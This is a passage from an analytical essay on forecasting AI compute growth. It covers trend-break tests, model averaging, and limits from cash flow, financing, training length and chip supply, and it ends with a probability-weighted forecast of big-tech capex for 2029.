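For four years the curves stay within about 6% of each other. By year 8 the exponential is 2.4 times as high as the lower S-curve. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the lower curve's first five values would give growth of 1.71x a year and miss no point by more than 3%. Capex has a yearly volatility of about 18%, which would hide a bend that small.

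The ceiling is even harder to estimate than the bend, since the two S-curves have nearly the same early data but ceilings that differ by a factor of five. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. According to *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020), epidemiologists likewise can estimate the total number of infections only once the data have visibly departed from exponential growth. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues fitted a model to Spain's COVID-19 cases and found that even a slowdown in new infections did not reveal when the peak would come.

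A similar dispute exists about AI capabilities. The research organisation METR measures the time horizon of AI agents, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the agents complete half the time. METR fits an exponential curve to these measurements. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves instead and projects a plateau in the near future, unless another breakthrough brings gains as large as those from reasoning models. Because it covers few AI models, the paper compares the curves by how well they fit the data used to estimate them. As the table shows, a better fit to those data is little evidence that a curve will forecast better.

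### Testing for a change in trend

A forecaster can also ask whether growth has already changed. The simplest test compares average growth before and after a given date. In the capex series of four companies used for the backtest, growth averaged 1.25x a year through 2023 and 1.60x in 2024 and 2025. With n₁ yearly changes before the break and n₂ after it, the test statistic is

t = (difference in average drift) / (s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

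where s is the volatility around the two averages. Here t = 0.241 / (0.153 × √(1/8 + 1/2)) = 2.0, which gives a p-value of 0.08 (arithmetic).

That p-value is valid only if the analyst chose 2023 before looking at the data. If each side of the break must contain at least two changes, there are seven possible dates, and 2023 gives the largest t. With seven independent tests and no real change, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is 30%. These tests share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of dates tried, which raises the threshold for t from 2.3 to 3.6. This is too strict when tests overlap, and a simulation would give a threshold between 2.3 and 3.6.

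One more year of data may not be enough to show that the growth factor has changed. Platformonomics' figures for the four companies' 2025 capex and latest guidance imply growth of about 1.75x in 2026. Adding that year raises t to 2.7, still below the threshold of 3.5 after correcting for eight possible break dates, although the two series define capex slightly differently.

A real slowdown is just as hard to detect in a short series. Suppose capex grows 1.7x a year for three years and 1.3x a year after that, with a known volatility of 0.18. The gap between the two drifts is 0.27. For a test at the 5% level to detect this gap 80% of the time, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With three years before the break, the standard error of the earlier drift alone is 0.18/√3 = 0.10, so the gap cannot exceed 2.6 standard errors, however many years follow. The test would need about seven years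 of data on each side of the break. Fewer could be enough if shocks faded instead of lasting.

### Averaging over models

Instead of choosing between constant growth and a break, a forecaster can keep both models and weight them. A common method uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra quantity the analyst had to estimate:

BIC = n ln(SS/n) + k ln n.

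Here n is the number of observations, SS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of estimated quantities. If the models seemed equally plausible beforehand, each gets a weight proportional to e^(−BIC/2).

For the ten capex changes from 2016 to 2025, BIC gives the break model a weight of 70% if the analyst treats the date of the break as known, and 43% if the date counts as another estimated parameter. Averaging the two models' drifts with these weights gives a forecast of 1.51x growth for the next year in the first case and 1.43x in the second. BIC is only a rough approximation with ten observations, and the result can depend heavily on how the analyst counts parameters.

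Averaging the models is still better than picking one, because the forecast then includes the possibility that another model is right. But when models fit equally well, as the exponential and the S-curves do through year 4, the data barely change the forecaster's initial weights. Those weights have to come from evidence about what could stop the growth.

### Capex and the cash to pay for it

Several inputs to AI compute cannot keep growing at their current rates. A forecast for each one depends on arithmetic about its limit and a guess about what companies will do when they reach it.

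The best-documented limit on growth in AI compute is the cash available to pay for it. Capex at the five large technology companies grew about 70% a year while their operating cash flow grew about 23%, and capex overtook cash flow about when Epoch AI had projected. Changing the start date of the cash-flow fit kept the projected crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026.

*Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. The trends were less accurate for individual companies. Alphabet was due to cross in early 2027, but *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) reports that its free cash flow turned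 negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Meta crossed a year ahead of its trend date. A single quarter can mislead. Alphabet's third-quarter cash flow, for example, included a European Commission fine and the cost of building up an inventory of its own chips.

When a company's capex exceeds its operating cash flow, it must fund the difference from another source. The claim that capex growth must then slow is conjecture, and so far it hasn't slowed. Alphabet still plans to increase capex significantly in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, and Alphabet raised about $41 billion from debt and share sales. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

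The five companies have cut share buybacks, their easiest source of extra money, by 83% to $13.6 billion, so there is little left to cut. Scaling the nine-month figures up to a full year and extending both trends puts capex about $370 billion above operating cash flow in 2027 and more than $1 trillion above it in 2028. Lenders and shareholders would presumably balk at some point, but nobody can calculate when.

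### How long a training run can usefully last

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Based on data from 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. This growth can't continue for long, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms and overtake a run already under way.

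The best length follows from how fast those improve. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve with drift g, and a run keeps whatever was available when it started. A run of T years that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount of useful computation proportional to

T × e^(−gT),

which is largest at T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35x. That gives 12 / ln(3 × 1.35) = 8.6 months, the same as its published figure. On trend, training runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

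Training runs fairly clearly have a maximum useful length, but its value is uncertain. If algorithms improve only 2x a year, the best length works out to about 12 months, and if they improve 6x, it is under 6 months. This range is so wide that frontier runs may already have reached the limit. Compute would still grow after that, though without longer runs, growth of 5x a year would fall to 5/1.4 = 3.6x, and developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

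### Leading laboratories and the world's compute

A leading AI developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total only while its share of that total is small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then double in about 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five, around the end of 2030. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

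The two companies' share of the world's compute can't exceed 100%, so their compute can't keep growing faster than the total forever. But the date they would reach that limit depends on the small gap between their growth rate and the world's, each known from only a year or two of data. In the illustration, the world's total grows 3x a year and the two companies would have all of it in 2031. If the total grew 3.5x a year, they would reach that point around the end of 2037 (arithmetic). Epoch AI calls its estimates of the companies' compute tentative and says there isn't enough evidence to draw stable trend lines.

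To keep growing 4x a year after using up the headroom, the leading developers would need the whole industry to more than double its capex every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

### Chips and power

Epoch AI found in 2024 that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that size in spring 2029. At 3x a year, it would reach it at the end of 2030. These dates are only a loose guide to when supply could limit growth, because the 2 × 10²⁹ figure is an estimate of what suppliers could provide, based on conservative assumptions about each bottleneck, and suppliers can change their plans in response to demand.

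Supply is already tight. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Intel blamed shortages of packaging, memory and other components for holding back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026), and late deliveries had led Microsoft to trim its 2026 capex. These facts don't show whether growth will be lower for years or whether some purchases will arrive a few quarters late.

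The size of the economy also limits compute growth, though that limit is further off. Epoch AI's research page *AI data centers* puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. If that investment grew 1.7x a year and nominal GDP grew 5% a year, the share would pass 10% in about four years (calculated from these figures). A 10% share is possible, but few people would expect it without evidence that AI was paying for itself.

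### Why limits often give way

People who expected compute growth to hit a ceiling soon have a poor record. Critics of OpenAI's 2018 trend were right that growth of 11.5x a year couldn't last, yet compute still grew more than fourfold a year between 2020 and 2025. Wall Street's January consensus forecast of AI capex for 2026 also turned out to be much too low. By July, the consensus had risen from about $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026).

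Budgets can grow because revenue does, and companies can also borrow against revenue they don't have yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in data centres and chips. Anthropic announced the plan when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed about $35 billion of debt for Google's chips and $15 billion for five data centres. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

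The case shows that outside finance can be large, but not that it is unlimited. Lenders relied heavily on Broadcom, which supported $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google, which supported the rent on the data centres. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support cost 8.5% a year, compared with 5.75% for most of the rest. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is now spending more than it takes in. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing systems through 2028. At the first deal's price of up to $35 billion per gigawatt, that works out to around $700 billion.

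Companies can also get around a shortage of one input by using more of another. Since 2024, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has grown 2.3x a year, while the record for computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year. Newer chips and better-equipped sites have therefore raised computing capacity per unit of power by a factor of about 1.4 each year (3.3 ÷ 2.3). Similarly, a developer that can't make its training runs any longer can use more chips or spread a run over several sites.

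Such substitutions usually cost money. Using more chips to get around the limit on training length adds to capex, which already exceeds operating cash flow, and so makes the financing problem worse. Finance therefore seems to me the most likely cause of a slowdown before 2030, though the date of that slowdown is conjecture.

### Turning a limit into a forecast

To turn a limit on growth into a forecast, forecasters need to attach a probability to it. They can choose one growth rate before the slowdown and another after it, then state the chance that the slowdown begins in each year, given that it hasn't already begun. The forecast is a mixture of the resulting paths, weighted by their probabilities.

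This example forecasts the five companies' capex in 2029, starting from the provisional $800 billion for 2026. On the fast path, capex grows 1.7x a year. If outside finance dries up, it grows only as fast as operating cash flow, or 1.23x a year. The example assumes that the chance of this beginning is 20% in 2027 and 30% in each of the next two years. The chance is lower in 2027 because the companies have already told investors to expect higher spending that year. All three probabilities are judgements, and the rest of the forecast is calculated.

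| Slowdown begins in | Probability | Capex in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | $1.5 trillion |
| 2028 | 80% × 30% = 24% | $2.1 trillion |
| 2029 | 56% × 30% = 17% | $2.8 trillion |
| Later or never | 39% | $3.9 trillion |

Each path is also subject to ordinary shocks. With a yearly volatility of 0.2, the standard deviation after three years is 0.2√3 = 0.35 log units around each value in the table. The mixture then has a median of $2.7 trillion and a 90% interval from $1.1 trillion to $5.9 trillion. The fast path alone has a median of $3.9 trillion and an interval from $2.2 trillion to $6.9 trillion. Allowing for a slowdown therefore halves the lower end of the interval and reduces the upper end by only about 15%, whereas a symmetrical widening would raise the upper end. The central growth rate also falls each year, much as in a damped trend, but here the forecaster has stated the reason.

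The two forecasts differ most clearly on low outcomes. The mixture gives a 31% chance that capex will be below $2 trillion in 2029, while the fast path alone gives 3%. Halving all three slowdown probabilities lowers the mixture's figure to 18%, so anyone who publishes such a forecast should publish the yearly probabilities too. The mixture's interval is still somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats both growth rates as known.

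Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, follow one slower path through to AI capabilities. They use OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They convert it into time horizons with

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth,

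where growth means drift. Halving the drift of compute therefore halves the drift of the time horizon. On this path, AI agents can complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the 2019–2025 trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

The proportional rule assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can run experiments, which take compute. It therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more chips. If human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues also found that horizons mostly rose steadily with training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but the gains seemed to shrink at the highest levels of compute. If that pattern is real, slower compute growth delays week-long horizons by seven years instead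 of two. Whitfill and colleagues call the slower-growth scenario mainly illustrative and give no probability that OpenAI's compute will follow it. It would need one, like the paths in the capex example, before anyone could score it.
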